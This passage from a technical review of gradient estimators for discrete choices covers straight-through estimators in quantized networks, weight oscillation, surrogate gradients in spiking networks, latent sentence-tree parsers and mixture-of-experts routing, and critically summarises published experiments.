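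M(w) = c + α ∫ du/S′(u), integrated from c to w,

where c is any threshold. The factor α is the width of the bin divided by the integral of 1/S′ across the whole bin. It keeps the stretched bin as wide as the original, so M leaves every threshold in place.

For example, suppose a bin runs from 0 to 1, and S′ is ½ in the middle half and 2 in the outer quarters. (Schoenbauer and colleagues assume an S′ without jumps, but this one makes the arithmetic easy.) The integral of 1/S′ is 0.125 + 1 + 0.125 = 1.25, so α = 0.8. A weight at 0.25 then corresponds to a straight-through weight at 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1.

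One step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches of data, takes w to w − ηgS′(w). Here η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the rounded weight. Because the slope of M is α/S′(w), the same step takes M(w) to approximately

M(w) − ηgS′(w) · α/S′(w) = M(w) − αηg,

which is a straight-through step with learning rate αη. So someone who starts a straight-through network at M(w) instead of w, and multiplies its learning rate by α, gets nearly the same training run.

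The approximation causes a small error at each step. Let E be the distance between M(w) in the first network and the matching underlying weight in the straight-through network. Then

E(next) ≤ E + αη|g − g̃| + (αL′/2)(ηL₊g/L₋)²,

where g̃ is the slope in the straight-through network, L₋ and L₊ are the smallest and largest values of S′, and L′ limits how quickly S′ can change. (Schoenbauer and colleagues print the last term without its α, which follows from their definition of M.) The last term shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance but cuts this error to a quarter at each step, so the total still falls. The middle term is zero as long as the two networks have identical rounded weights, as they do at the start. Once a single weight crosses a threshold earlier in one network than in the other, however,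 the slopes for all the other weights can differ too, and the gap can feed itself.

With Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, no adjustment is needed. The pseudo-derivative multiplies both the gradient and its recent size by nearly the same factor, so the factor cancels. This half of the result is more useful because language models are usually trained with Adam or its relatives.

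The theorem requires S′ to be positive, smooth and the same in every bin. A common kind of pseudo-derivative is zero outside the range of levels, so it fails the positivity condition. Schoenbauer and colleagues show that this kind behaves like a straight-through estimator with a matching cut-off. The theorem covers rounded weights but not rounded activations.

### How close the networks are in practice

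Schoenbauer and colleagues tested this with two-bit weights and a pseudo-derivative built from tanh curves. They trained a small network on MNIST, and they trained ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. To judge whether the differences were large, they also trained each network with the original pseudo-derivative but a 1% higher learning rate. The table gives the share of rounded weights that ended on the same level as in the original run.

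| Network and optimiser | Straight-through instead | Learning rate 1% higher |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, Adam | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| ResNet50, SGD | 68.9% | 75.6% |
| ResNet50, Adam | 72.2% | 76.3% |

On MNIST, changing the estimator has about as much effect as a trivial change to the learning rate. The ResNet50 result is weaker than Schoenbauer and colleagues' phrase "almost exactly the same way" suggests. Under SGD, nearly a third of the weights ended on different levels when the estimator changed, against a quarter when the learning rate changed. The set-up also raises the agreement, because the two ResNet50 runs were identical for the first 10 of 100 passes through the data, and any weight that never left its first level agrees automatically. Leaving out the adjustments to the starting weights and learning rate lowered the agreement under SGD only from 68.9% to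 67.5%, so M accounts for little of it at this scale.

Switching between straight-through and the tanh rule barely changed accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. Under SGD, straight-through reached 69.8% and the tanh rule 68.8%; under Adam, they reached 70.0% and 69.4%. This evidence gives little reason to use a more complicated pseudo-derivative for weights, and Schoenbauer and colleagues advise people to stop worrying about "gradient error" altogether.

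That advice goes further than the theorem. Both networks in every comparison are trained with the slope of the loss at the rounded weight, and they differ only in the positive number that multiplies it. Neither update rule uses the amount the loss would change if the weight moved to the next level. If straight-through leads to a poor choice of levels, so do the other rules in the family, and comparing them can't reveal the problem.

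### One weight that never settles

An example with a single weight shows an error that the whole family shares. Let q(w) quantize the weight w to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.5, and let the loss be ½(q(w) − 0.3)². Level 0 is better, with a loss of 0.045 compared with 0.245 at level 1.

When the weight rounds to 0, the slope of the loss is −0.3, so each step raises the underlying weight by 0.3η. When it rounds to 1, the slope is 0.7, so each step lowers it by 0.7η. The weight therefore moves towards the threshold from either side and then oscillates around it. With η = 0.1 and a start at 0.2, it reaches 0.5 after ten steps. It then cycles through 0.43, 0.46, 0.49, 0.52, 0.45, 0.48, 0.51, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.50, and three of these ten values round to 1.

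This follows from the balance between the two speeds. If the weight spends a share f of its time at level 1, the upward and downward movements cancel when 0.7f = 0.3(1 − f), which gives f = 0.3. The average rounded weight then equals the target. But the network always uses either level 0 or level 1, so its average loss is 0.105, more than twice the loss at level 0. The excess comes from the same variance term that the straight-through estimator omits in the yes-or-no example. If the program rounded up at random with probability p, the expected loss would be 0.045 + 0.2p, and training with an unbiased estimator would take p to 0.

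A smaller learning rate shrinks the movement around the threshold but leaves the 30% unchanged. Nagel and colleagues show that the popular pseudo-derivatives can't stop the oscillation either, because they multiply the slope by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign. Close to the threshold, this multiplier is nearly constant, so it has the same effect as a smaller learning rate.

Ichikawa and colleagues found the same leftover error in a model with a very large number of weights. They studied linear regression with rounded weights and rounded inputs, and derived equations for how the test error changes during training as the number of weights goes to infinity. The error typically stays on a plateau, drops sharply and then levels off, and the length of the plateau depends on the range that the levels cover. When the learning rate is very small, rounding the weights adds

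σ² Δ² p(1 − p)

to the final error. Here Δ is the distance between levels, p is how far the ideal weight lies between the two nearest levels, and σ² is the average square of a rounded input. With Δ = 1, p = 0.3 and σ² = 1, this is 0.21, which matches the one-weight example once we allow for the ½ in its loss. Setting every weight to its nearest level would add only 0.09.

Weights that can substitute for each other avoid oscillation. Suppose ten weights have the same input, and the loss depends only on whether their sum is 3. As soon as exactly three of them round to 1, the gradient is zero for all ten and training stops at a perfect solution. So oscillation should do the most damage where each output depends on only a few weights.

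### Oscillation in real networks

Nagel and colleagues found this pattern in MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier in which some layers compute each output from very few weights. They trained it on ImageNet with three-bit weights, and 4.93% of its weights were still oscillating at the end of training. In one of the layers with few weights per output, a large fraction of the underlying weights were right at the thresholds.

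Part of the damage was easy to repair. Batch normalization rescales each layer's outputs by their mean and variance, and it keeps running averages of both during training for later use. The oscillating weights had corrupted these averages. Recomputing them after training raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 65.0% to 69.5% and reduced the standard deviation between random seeds from 1.23 points to 0.04. It did almost nothing for ResNet-18, where each output sums over many more weights, so the jumps average out.

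The rest of the damage comes from the weights themselves. Nagel and colleagues took the trained MobileNetV2 and redrew its oscillating weights at random, choosing each level with a probability that matched the share of time the weight had spent there. The redrawn networks had an average training loss of 1.355, compared with 1.357 for the original trained network, so the levels where those weights stopped were no better than a random draw. When they searched for a good combination of levels for the same weights, the training loss fell to 1.307 and the accuracy rose from 69.5% to 70.1%.

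They got a slightly better result, 70.3% accuracy, by preventing the oscillation during training. Their method freezes a weight at its more frequent level once the weight has changed direction too often, which would give the right answer of 0 in the one-weight example. The gain over the ordinary run was 0.8 points, more than ten times the standard deviation between seeds. Both runs used the same architecture, loss and data, so the training rule clearly changed the solution, though freezing supplements straight-through rather than replacing it with an unbiased method. The gains were larger when they also rounded the activations. Freezing raised the accuracy of a smaller network, MobileNetV3-Small, from 52.0% to 58.9% at three bits.

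### Can oscillation be useful?

Wenshøj and colleagues think that oscillation is the main reason quantization-aware training works. For a linear model with one weight, they split the straight-through gradient into two parts:

(slope of the loss at the unrounded weight) + x²(q(w) − w),

where x is the input. The second part pushes the weight away from the level it rounds to and towards the nearest threshold. In the one-weight example with w = 0.2, the first part is −0.1 and the second is −0.2, which add up to the slope of −0.3.

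They then trained networks with unrounded weights and added a penalty whose straight-through gradient is proportional to the second part. This made the weights of ResNet-18 cluster at the thresholds and oscillate, much as they do in quantization-aware training. After rounding to three bits, the network reached 84.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.7% for quantization-aware training. An ordinary network rounded to three bits was no better than guessing, so the push towards the thresholds must account for most of the benefit at this precision. With only three levels, the penalty gave 44.6% and quantization-aware training 77.0%, so the push doesn't account for all of the benefit at lower precision.

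The robustness that Wenshøj and colleagues report comes with their penalty and not with oscillation in general, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. When they trained ResNet-18 for three bits and then rounded it to four, the network trained with the penalty got 87.6%, while the one from ordinary quantization-aware training got 17.4%. A small vision transformer got 86.7% at four bits with ordinary quantization-aware training and 95.4% with the penalty.

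It also isn't clear that oscillation is the cause, because the two methods differ in which weights they use in the forward pass as well as in how the weights oscillate. The network with the penalty uses its unrounded weights, so training directly improves how well those weights perform, and rounding them to more closely spaced levels gives a network closer to the unrounded one. Quantization-aware training never runs the unrounded weights.

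### Rounded activations

An activation depends on the input, so the expected loss has a slope and "biased" has its usual meaning. The argument behind the equivalence theorem fails here because the pseudo-derivative multiplies the gradient by a different number for each input, and no fixed map of the weights can compensate for this.

In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) compared three straight-through rules with the true gradient. They studied a two-layer network whose hidden units output 0 or 1. They assumed that the inputs were Gaussian and that another network of the same form generated the labels, which let them write down the exact gradient of the expected loss. The identity rule always uses a slope of 1. The ReLU rule uses 1 when the unit's input is positive and 0 otherwise. The clipped ReLU rule uses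 1 when the input is between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise.

The average estimate from the ReLU and clipped ReLU rules never points against the true gradient, and it vanishes only where the true expected loss has a minimum or a saddle point. If the steps are small enough, each one lowers the loss, and training converges to such a point. The identity rule's average estimate also never points against the true gradient, but it doesn't vanish at one kind of local minimum, and the loss starts to rise again as training approaches that minimum.

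This would do little harm in the theoretical model, because the minimum is a bad one, where the first-layer weights point in exactly the wrong direction, and the identity rule's estimate does vanish at the best solution. In real networks, the instability was harmful. Yin and colleagues trained three image classifiers with rounded activations and full-precision weights, changing only the backward rule. The table gives validation accuracy, on MNIST for LeNet-5 and on CIFAR-10 for the others.

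| Network | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 4 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| VGG-11 | 4 | 90.2% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| VGG-11 | 2 | 86.6% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 54.2% | 86.6% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20 | 2 | 46.5% | 48.1% | 88.4% |

These are matched comparisons, and the 37-point gap on four-bit ResNet-20 is far larger than any effect the choice of rule had with rounded weights. To test whether the identity rule had only failed to find the good solutions, Yin and colleagues took the weights that the ReLU and clipped ReLU rules had found and continued training with the identity rule at a tiny learning rate. The loss rose within the first 20 passes through the data, and after a normal training schedule the network ended at a much worse solution. The loss function was the same throughout, so the backward rule determined which of its minima training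 could stay in.

Clipped ReLU probably does best because it matches the rounded activation at both ends. When a unit is at its highest or lowest level, a small change in its input doesn't affect its output, so the clipped rule sends no gradient.

### A rule that makes hidden units redundant

The identity rule can also change what the hidden units compute. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) considers a network with m hidden on/off units that classifies inputs as y = 1 or y = −1. The output weights are fixed at +1 or −1, up to a common scale, and training adjusts only the first layer.

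The identity rule ignores whether a hidden unit was on or off. Whenever an input x triggers an update, every unit's weight vector changes by the same multiple of yx, apart from the sign of the unit's output weight. If these vectors all start at zero, they therefore all equal the same vector u up to sign and scale. The network then classifies each input by the sign of u · x, which makes it a linear classifier however many hidden units it has. On/off hidden units can represent far more complicated boundaries, but training never produces them.

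Ying's update formula implies that all the units move along one shared direction even from a random start, so they all learn the same thing up to sign. An interpretability researcher who found hundreds of near-copies of one unit in such a network might conclude that the task needed only one direction, but the backward rule would have produced the copies regardless of the task. The ReLU rule avoids the copying because it updates only the units that were on, and different units are on for different inputs.

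Ying uses this simplicity to prove that the network generalises. If the network is wide enough, the identity rule follows the gradient of a different loss, max(0, −y u · x), which is convex and so much easier to analyse. Replacing one training example then changes the learned weights only a little on average. For data that a linear boundary separates with margin γ, and inputs of length at most R, a network chosen at random from those produced during one pass through n examples has an expected error of at most R²/(γ²n). With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this is 1%. Unlike Yin and colleagues, Ying doesn't assume Gaussian inputs or labels from another network. But the proof relies on the rule keeping the network linear, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to networks that make full use of their hidden units.

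### Pseudo-derivatives in spiking networks

Directly trained spiking networks also depend on pseudo-derivatives. *Energy-efficient traffic sign recognition using directly trained spiking neural networks* is a practical example. The alternative is to convert an ordinary trained network into a spiking one, but the converted network typically needs many more time steps to process an input.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function*, Zenke and Vogels (2021) tested which properties of the pseudo-derivative matter. They made an artificial task with ten classes of spike patterns, in which each of 20 inputs fires exactly once and only the timing carries information. They designed the task so that a network without a hidden layer would fail. They then trained the same network with three pseudo-derivative shapes (the slopes of two kinds of sigmoid,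 and a triangle), trying many widths and learning rates for each shape.

All three shapes reached about the same best accuracy and differed only in how carefully the width had to be chosen. A constant slope of 1, however, did about as badly as having no hidden layer. Ying's result suggests that this happens because a constant slope gives every hidden unit nearly the same training signal. That explanation may not fully apply here, because the spiking networks also train their output weights and process inputs over time.

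The height of the bump mattered more than its shape, and the pseudo-derivative most like the true derivative can be the worst choice. The true derivative of a spike is infinite at the threshold, so taller, narrower bumps resemble it more closely. Zenke and Vogels compared bumps of height 1 with bumps whose height grew as they narrowed. Both worked when gradients didn't pass through the network's feedback connections. When gradients did, the tall bumps reduced accuracy to chance. A gradient that passes through ten spikes is multiplied by the bump's height ten times, so a height of 10 alone makes it ten billion times larger.

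In a separate experiment, Zenke and Vogels added a penalty for frequent spiking. In most cases, they could reduce the number of spikes about a hundredfold before accuracy fell noticeably. This difference came from the loss, not the estimator, but it shows that similar accuracy is weak evidence that two surrogate derivatives lead to the same pattern of activity.

### What an analyst can read from the weights

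People use the network with its rounded weights, and the underlying weights may define a very different model. Wenshøj and colleagues' three-bit ResNet-18 scored 85.7% with its rounded weights but 16.9% with the underlying ones. Their three-bit vision transformer scored 88.1% with rounded weights and 86.9% with underlying ones, and a ResNet-18 trained at four bits showed no difference. The difference is easy to check, and an analyst who has only the full-precision checkpoint should run it both with and without rounding before studying it.

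An underlying weight's position inside its bin depends partly on the estimator. Under SGD, two networks can have the same rounded weights throughout training while an underlying weight is 0.25 in one and 0.1 in the other, as in the earlier example of M. A histogram with weights piled up at the thresholds is likewise a sign of straight-through training rather than a property of the data. A weight's distance from its level is not a measure of its importance.

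The history of an oscillating weight is more informative than its final value. In the one-weight example, the final value is 0 or 1 depending on when training stops, but the average over the last steps is 0.3, the value the weight would have had without rounding. Nagel and colleagues' redrawing experiment suggests testing any claim about a mechanism in a quantized network by redrawing the oscillating weights and checking whether the mechanism is still there. If it isn't, the claim holds only for the weights at the step where training stopped.

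These experiments measured accuracy, loss, weights and spike counts, so they don't establish whether quantization-aware training changes a network's features, meaning the concepts its units or directions represent. The two ResNet50 networks that Schoenbauer and colleagues trained under SGD would be a good place to start, because they differ in nearly a third of their rounded weights but by only one point of accuracy. Comparing their features with each other and with those of a full-precision ResNet50 would show whether the different weights implement the same features.

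## Sentence trees learned without supervision

Some networks make discrete choices that people want to interpret. From 2016, researchers built networks that learn to arrange the words of a sentence into a tree without being given correct trees to learn from. They took the resulting trees as evidence about how language is best organised. Over the next few years, other experiments showed that the trees were partly a result of how the networks learned.

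Linguists use trees to show which words belong together. In "I saw the man with the telescope", the last three words can attach to "the man", meaning he has the telescope, or to "saw the man", meaning I used it to see him. A constituent is a group of words that forms a unit. A binary tree builds constituents by joining two neighbouring units at a time until one unit covers the whole sentence. This seven-word sentence has 132 possible binary trees, and a twenty-word sentence has about 1.8 billion, so a network can't try them all.

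A tree-structured network combines the word vectors of a sentence in the order set by a tree. At each step, its composition function turns the vectors for two neighbouring words or phrases into one, until a single vector represents the whole sentence. Most of the models here use a Tree-LSTM, a composition function with gates that control how much information it keeps from each part. In latent tree learning, another part of the network, the parser, chooses the tree. The only training signal is a label for the whole sentence or pair of sentences, such as whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

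### Two parsers and the first reading of their trees

Yogatama, Blunsom and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Words into Sentences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a parser with the score-function estimator. Later papers call this model RL-SPINN. The parser reads a sentence from left to right and keeps a stack of unfinished phrases. At each step it either shifts, putting the next word on the stack, or reduces, merging the top two items. The reward is the log-probability the network assigns to the correct label.

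On a sentiment task, the model reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 85.3% for the same kind of network using conventional parse trees. Yogatama and colleagues reported that it discovered "linguistically intuitive structures", including noun phrases such as "a boy" and verb phrases such as "wearing sunglasses". They picked these examples by hand. They also showed stranger phrases, such as "playing frisbee in", and noted that the trees leaned left overall.

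*Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures* (Choi, Yoo and Lee, 2017) introduced the Gumbel Tree-LSTM, which has no stack. At each step, the model composes every pair of neighbours, scores each result by its dot product with a learned vector, and merges one pair, until one vector is left. During training, straight-through Gumbel-softmax picks the pair and supplies the gradient. At test time, the model merges the pair with the highest score. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that the estimator is biased but said it works well in practice. Their 100-dimensional model reached 82.6% on SNLI, a large entailment dataset, after 0.6 hours of training. Yogatama and colleagues' model had reached 80.5% after three to four days.

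Choi and colleagues also compared the trees from a model trained on entailment with those from a model trained on sentiment. In one sentence, the entailment model grouped "i love this" first and the sentiment model grouped "this very much". They hypothesised that the best tree depends on the task and may not always follow ordinary syntax. They based this claim about language on a few example trees and the models' accuracy, and did not show how much the trees would differ between two runs on the same task.

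### Trees that match no grammar

In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) rebuilt both models in shared code and trained each five times. They measured agreement between trees with F1. Two binary trees over the same sentence have the same number of constituents, so F1 is the percentage they share.

The accuracy column gives the best run's accuracy on MultiNLI, an entailment dataset with longer and more varied sentences than SNLI. The grammar column gives agreement with the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences that linguists parsed by hand. Depth is the average number of steps from the top of the tree to a word. The first row shows a network with the same architecture as RL-SPINN that learned to parse from a conventional parser's trees.

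| Source of trees | Accuracy | Grammar | Between runs | Left-branching trees | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to parse | 66.9% | 53.4 | 71.5 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3% | 13.2 | 92.7 | 95.0 | 8.6 |
| Gumbel Tree-LSTM | 69.5% | 19.0 | 49.9 | 32.6 | 4.1 |
| Random | 68.0% | 21.3 | 32.6 | 27.9 | 4.4 |
| Balanced | 68.2% | 21.3 | 100 | 21.7 | 3.9 |

Both latent-tree models agree with the Penn Treebank less than random trees do, the Gumbel Tree-LSTM by about two points and RL-SPINN by about eight. RL-SPINN's runs agree with each other 92.7% of the time, but its trees are almost entirely left-branching. The parser joins the first two words, then adds the third, then the fourth, whatever the words are. It can do this by reducing whenever possible, which requires only a single large bias weight. The model is then roughly an ordinary recurrent network, which reads one word at a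 time. Agreement between random seeds therefore doesn't show that a structure came from the data.

The Gumbel Tree-LSTM's trees were less uniform and much shallower. The model joined the first two words of a sentence 77.4% of the time, compared with about half for random trees, even when this produced constituents like "Kings frequently". It also joined negation words to whatever came next about 67% of the time, compared with 34% for random trees. Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees help because each word passes through fewer compositions before reaching the classifier, which makes the composition function easier to learn.

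A network given random trees reached 68.0% accuracy, one given a conventional parser's trees reached 68.2%, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with no tree, reached 69.1%. The networks with trees first passed the words through a small recurrent layer, which may already provide much of what a tree would. Without that layer, random trees lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Either way, the loss differs little between good and bad trees, so the trees a network learns depend mainly on the architecture, the starting weights and the gradient estimator.

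RL-SPINN, trained with the score function, produces left-branching trees, and the Gumbel Tree-LSTM, trained with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, produces shallow ones. Either shape could come from the architecture rather than the gradient estimator, because the two models build trees differently. RL-SPINN makes a series of two-way choices from left to right, so a constant preference for one option gives a left-branching tree. The Gumbel Tree-LSTM compares all the neighbouring pairs at once and can start anywhere in the sentence.

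### A task that needs the right tree

Perhaps the models didn't learn grammar because they didn't need it. To test this, Nangia and Bowman (2018) designed *ListOps*, a task in which the correct tree is known and makes the answer easy to compute. Each example is a nested expression such as [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0], whose answer is 9. The operations are maximum, minimum, median and the last digit of the sum. In the correct tree, each constituent is a number, a closing bracket or part of one list, so a network that follows this tree only has to remember one operation and a running result. A network that reads from left to right has to remember every list that is still open, and the trees are 9.6 levels deep on average.

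A Tree-LSTM given the correct trees reached 98.7% accuracy. Over four runs, the LSTM averaged 71.5%, RL-SPINN 60.7% and the Gumbel Tree-LSTM 57.6%. Both latent-tree models therefore did worse than a network with no tree, even though knowing the correct tree nearly solves the task. Their trees agreed between runs about as much as random trees do. On average, RL-SPINN's trees shared 39.8% of their constituents with the correct trees and the Gumbel Tree-LSTM's shared 44.5%, compared with 41.6% for purely left-branching trees.

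The models also fail when the loss rewards the right tree, so the failure must lie in how they learn. Biased gradients can't be the whole explanation, because RL-SPINN also failed, and its score-function gradient is unbiased.

### When the parser and the composition function lock each other in

A latent-tree model learns a parser and a composition function together, and each affects the other's training. The composition function is trained only on the trees that the parser picks, and the parser learns which trees give a low loss with the current composition function. The same can happen between the experts and the router in a mixture-of-experts model.

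Suppose the parser chooses between two trees and at first picks the right one 10% of the time. The composition function is trained nine times as often on the wrong tree, and soon the loss is 1.0 with the wrong tree and 1.5 with the right one. An estimator with no bias and no variance would give the exact gradient for the right tree's score, which is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.5 − 1.0) = 0.045. This is positive, so gradient descent makes the parser pick the right tree even less often, although with equal training the right tree's loss might have fallen to 0.1.

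The composition function typically learns faster than the parser because its gradient is less noisy, so the parser gets stuck near the trees it started with. In *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019) call this the co-adaptation problem, following a 2017 paper by Drozdov and Bowman. They kept the Gumbel Tree-LSTM's way of merging neighbours but gave the parser its own parameters, trained it with the score-function estimator, and added a reward for keeping its choices varied. They also made two other changes to help the parser keep up with the composition function.

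The first was a better baseline. Havrylov and colleagues used the loss on the same expression with the tree that the parser would pick at test time. A moving average of recent losses makes trees for long expressions look worse than trees for short ones simply because long expressions are harder. The other change was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that takes several steps on the same sampled trees, 15 in these experiments, and clips the objective to discourage large changes in any tree's probability.

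The full method reached 99.2% accuracy on ListOps. The table shows the average accuracy and standard deviation over five runs with parts of the method removed.

| Baseline | Without PPO | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 ± 3.2 | 66.5 ± 5.9 |
| Moving average | 65.5 ± 4.7 | 67.5 ± 14.3 |
| Same expression, test-time tree | 64.0 ± 0.1 | 99.2 ± 0.5 |

The results table in Havrylov and colleagues' paper gives little support to their conclusion that an unbiased gradient for the parser is important. Every run without PPO used an unbiased gradient, and none of those settings averaged more than 66.2%. The successful method, which used PPO, is slightly biased because clipping ignores some of the sampled trees. The paper also has no run that uses the straight-through Gumbel-softmax gradient with everything else unchanged, so it doesn't show that removing that gradient's bias caused the gain over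 the Gumbel Tree-LSTM.

The better baseline and PPO worked reliably only when used together. The better baseline reduces variance but didn't help on its own, and PPO with a moving-average baseline averaged 67.5%, though its best run reached 96.0%. Accuracy fell to 64.7% when the parser and the composition function shared parameters. Replacing Adadelta with Adam lowered the average to 73.0%, though the best run still reached 99.0%.

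The successful parser had learned the rules of the expressions, not just a shortcut for the training set. After training on sequences of up to 130 tokens, it lost little accuracy on sequences of up to 1,000.

On real sentences, the same method still produced trivial trees. Most were close to balanced, and two of the four models trained on MultiNLI collapsed to left-branching trees. These results help separate the effects of the estimator from those of the architecture, because the model combines the Gumbel Tree-LSTM's merging procedure with RL-SPINN's type of gradient. The nearly balanced trees suggest that shallowness comes from the merging procedure and the task, since it persisted when the estimator changed. The left-branching trees show that this shape can arise without RL-SPINN's stack. Havrylov and colleagues attribute the collapse to training settings chosen for accuracy, which turned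 off the reward for varied choices and cut the parser's updates to one per batch.

### Changing only the variance

Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, ran a cleaner experiment on the Gumbel Tree-LSTM. Their Gumbel-Rao estimator averages the gradient over K draws of Gumbel noise that lead to the same choice, which in theory lowers only the variance. For one choice and a batch of B examples, the variance is

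(variance from the noise, given the choice)/(BK) + (variance from the choice itself)/B,

so more draws reduce only the first part.

They trained on ListOps expressions of limited length at three temperatures. The table gives test accuracy for the ordinary estimator and for Gumbel-Rao with 1,000 draws.

| Maximum length | Estimator | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 38.8% | 59.3% | 65.8% |
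| 10 | Gumbel-Rao | 66.5% | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| 25 | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 41.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| 25 | Gumbel-Rao | 60.2% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| 50 | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 46.8% | 56.8% | 59.6% |
| 50 | Gumbel-Rao | 60.0% | 59.8% | 59.9% |

Variance alone lowers the ordinary estimator's score by up to 28 points at τ = 0.01, but by about one point or less at τ = 1, the setting Choi and colleagues used. Noise from the Gumbel draws therefore doesn't explain why the original model failed.

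Lowering the temperature changes the Gumbel-Rao estimator's bias, but accuracy in those rows varies by at most one point across a hundredfold range of temperatures. Some bias remains even at very low temperatures, and this experiment can't show its effect. In Liu and colleagues' results on ListOps, ReinMax beat straight-through by less than two points, which also suggests that a modest correction to the bias doesn't produce a working parser.

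Public implementations of Gumbel-Rao omit a derivative, so the two estimators may not have exactly the same bias in practice. Paulus and colleagues also report only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the trees themselves changed.

### The same backward pass with a softer forward pass

The strongest sign that straight-through gradients can damage learned trees comes from *Learning Latent Trees with Stochastic Perturbations and Differentiable Dynamic Programming* (Corro and Titov, 2019). The paper used dependency trees, in which each word attaches to another word instead of joining a phrase. It turned ListOps into a task of labelling each operation with its number of operands. The part of the network that predicts these labels receives only the tree, with identical vectors in place of the tokens. Given correct trees, it counts attachments and is right every time.

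The parser was trained in two ways. The straight-through version used a hard tree in the forward pass and the gradient of a softened parser in the backward pass. The relaxed version used the softened parser in both passes. Each version was trained with and without Gumbel noise, and all four resulting networks were tested with hard trees.

| Training | Noise | Label accuracy | Correct attachments |
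|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | No | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| Relaxed | No | 98.1% | 83.2% |
| Straight-through | Yes | 77.0% | 83.2% |
| Relaxed | Yes | 99.6% | 99.7% |

With noise, the straight-through network attached about one word in six wrongly, and the relaxed one made almost no mistakes. Both used the same architecture, data and backward surrogate, but the relaxed network was trained on the loss of the softened trees, so the comparison isn't fully matched. The straight-through network's mismatch between forward and backward passes is a likely cause of the gap, but the relaxed network's smoother loss could produce the same gap by being easier to optimise.

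Two of these networks have the same share of correct attachments, 83.2%, but label accuracies of 77.0% and 98.1%. Corro and Titov suspect that in the more accurate one, the recurrent network that scores the attachments computed the answer itself and encoded it in the tree. A tree can therefore help a network without correctly describing the input, so high label accuracy does not show that the tree is correct.

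On MultiNLI, their relaxed model reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for the Gumbel Tree-LSTM, though the rest of the network differed too. In the examples they examined, every attachment ran from left to right. They suggest that the trees may have been working like a recurrent layer, which this model lacks.

### How much was the bias?

The best-supported explanation for the parser's failure on ListOps is co-adaptation made worse by gradient variance. The parser succeeded when separate parameters were combined with a less noisy gradient and repeated updates that let it keep pace with the composition function. An unbiased gradient was not enough on its own, nor was a less noisy one. Bias may have added to the failure, as Corro and Titov's results suggest, but no experiment here isolates its effect. Measuring it would require training Havrylov and colleagues' separate parser with the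 straight-through Gumbel-softmax gradient and as many updates as the policy-gradient version gets.

For real sentences, the main cause is that the entailment task barely rewards grammatical trees over other trees. A training method that solved ListOps still found trivial trees on entailment. Choi and colleagues' hypothesis that different tasks need different trees could still be true, but their model's trees are poor evidence for it, because two runs on the same task shared only about half their constituents.

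Work on this type of model has continued. *Unsupervised Learning of Explainable Parse Trees for Improved Generalisation* (2021), for example, adds attention to the Gumbel Tree-LSTM. The negative findings of 2017 and 2018 still hold for the two models tested by Williams and colleagues and by Nangia and Bowman, but they don't show what a later parser with a different objective or training method can learn.

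## Mixture-of-experts routers

Many of the largest language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many experts. The router has to choose among the experts while they are still learning, which is the same problem that held back the tree parsers. Researchers often take the router's choices as evidence of what each expert has learned, so it matters whether those choices depend on the gradient used to train the router.

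In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer contains a feed-forward block that processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this block with N experts. The router multiplies the token's hidden state x, the vector that represents the token at that layer, by a learned matrix. This gives each expert i a score zᵢ, and a softmax turns the scores into weights πᵢ. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest weights. If S is the set of those experts and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer outputs

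y = Σ πᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the experts in S.

Many models also rescale the chosen weights so that they sum to one. Running only the chosen experts saves a lot of computation. The model in *GRIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) runs two of the 16 experts in each layer, so it uses only 6.6 billion of its 42 billion parameters for each token.

### What the usual gradient leaves out

When a score changes, the output can change in two ways. The weights of the chosen experts shift, or the set S itself changes. Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMoE*, write out both terms and note that conventional training drops the second, because a tiny change in a score almost never changes S. This leaves

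∂L/∂zᵢ = Σ (∂L/∂y · Eⱼ(x)) ∂πⱼ/∂zᵢ, summed over the experts j in S.

Only the outputs of chosen experts appear in this formula.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs only the top one, its output y is a single number, and the loss is (y − 1)². For one token, the table gives each expert's weight, its output, and the loss if the router chose that expert. The last two columns give slopes of the loss with respect to each expert's score. A negative slope means training raises the score.

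| Expert | Weight | Output | Loss if chosen | Slope in ordinary training | Missing slope if the router samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | −0.288 | −0.043 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.01 | +0.144 | −0.137 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.096 | +0.106 |
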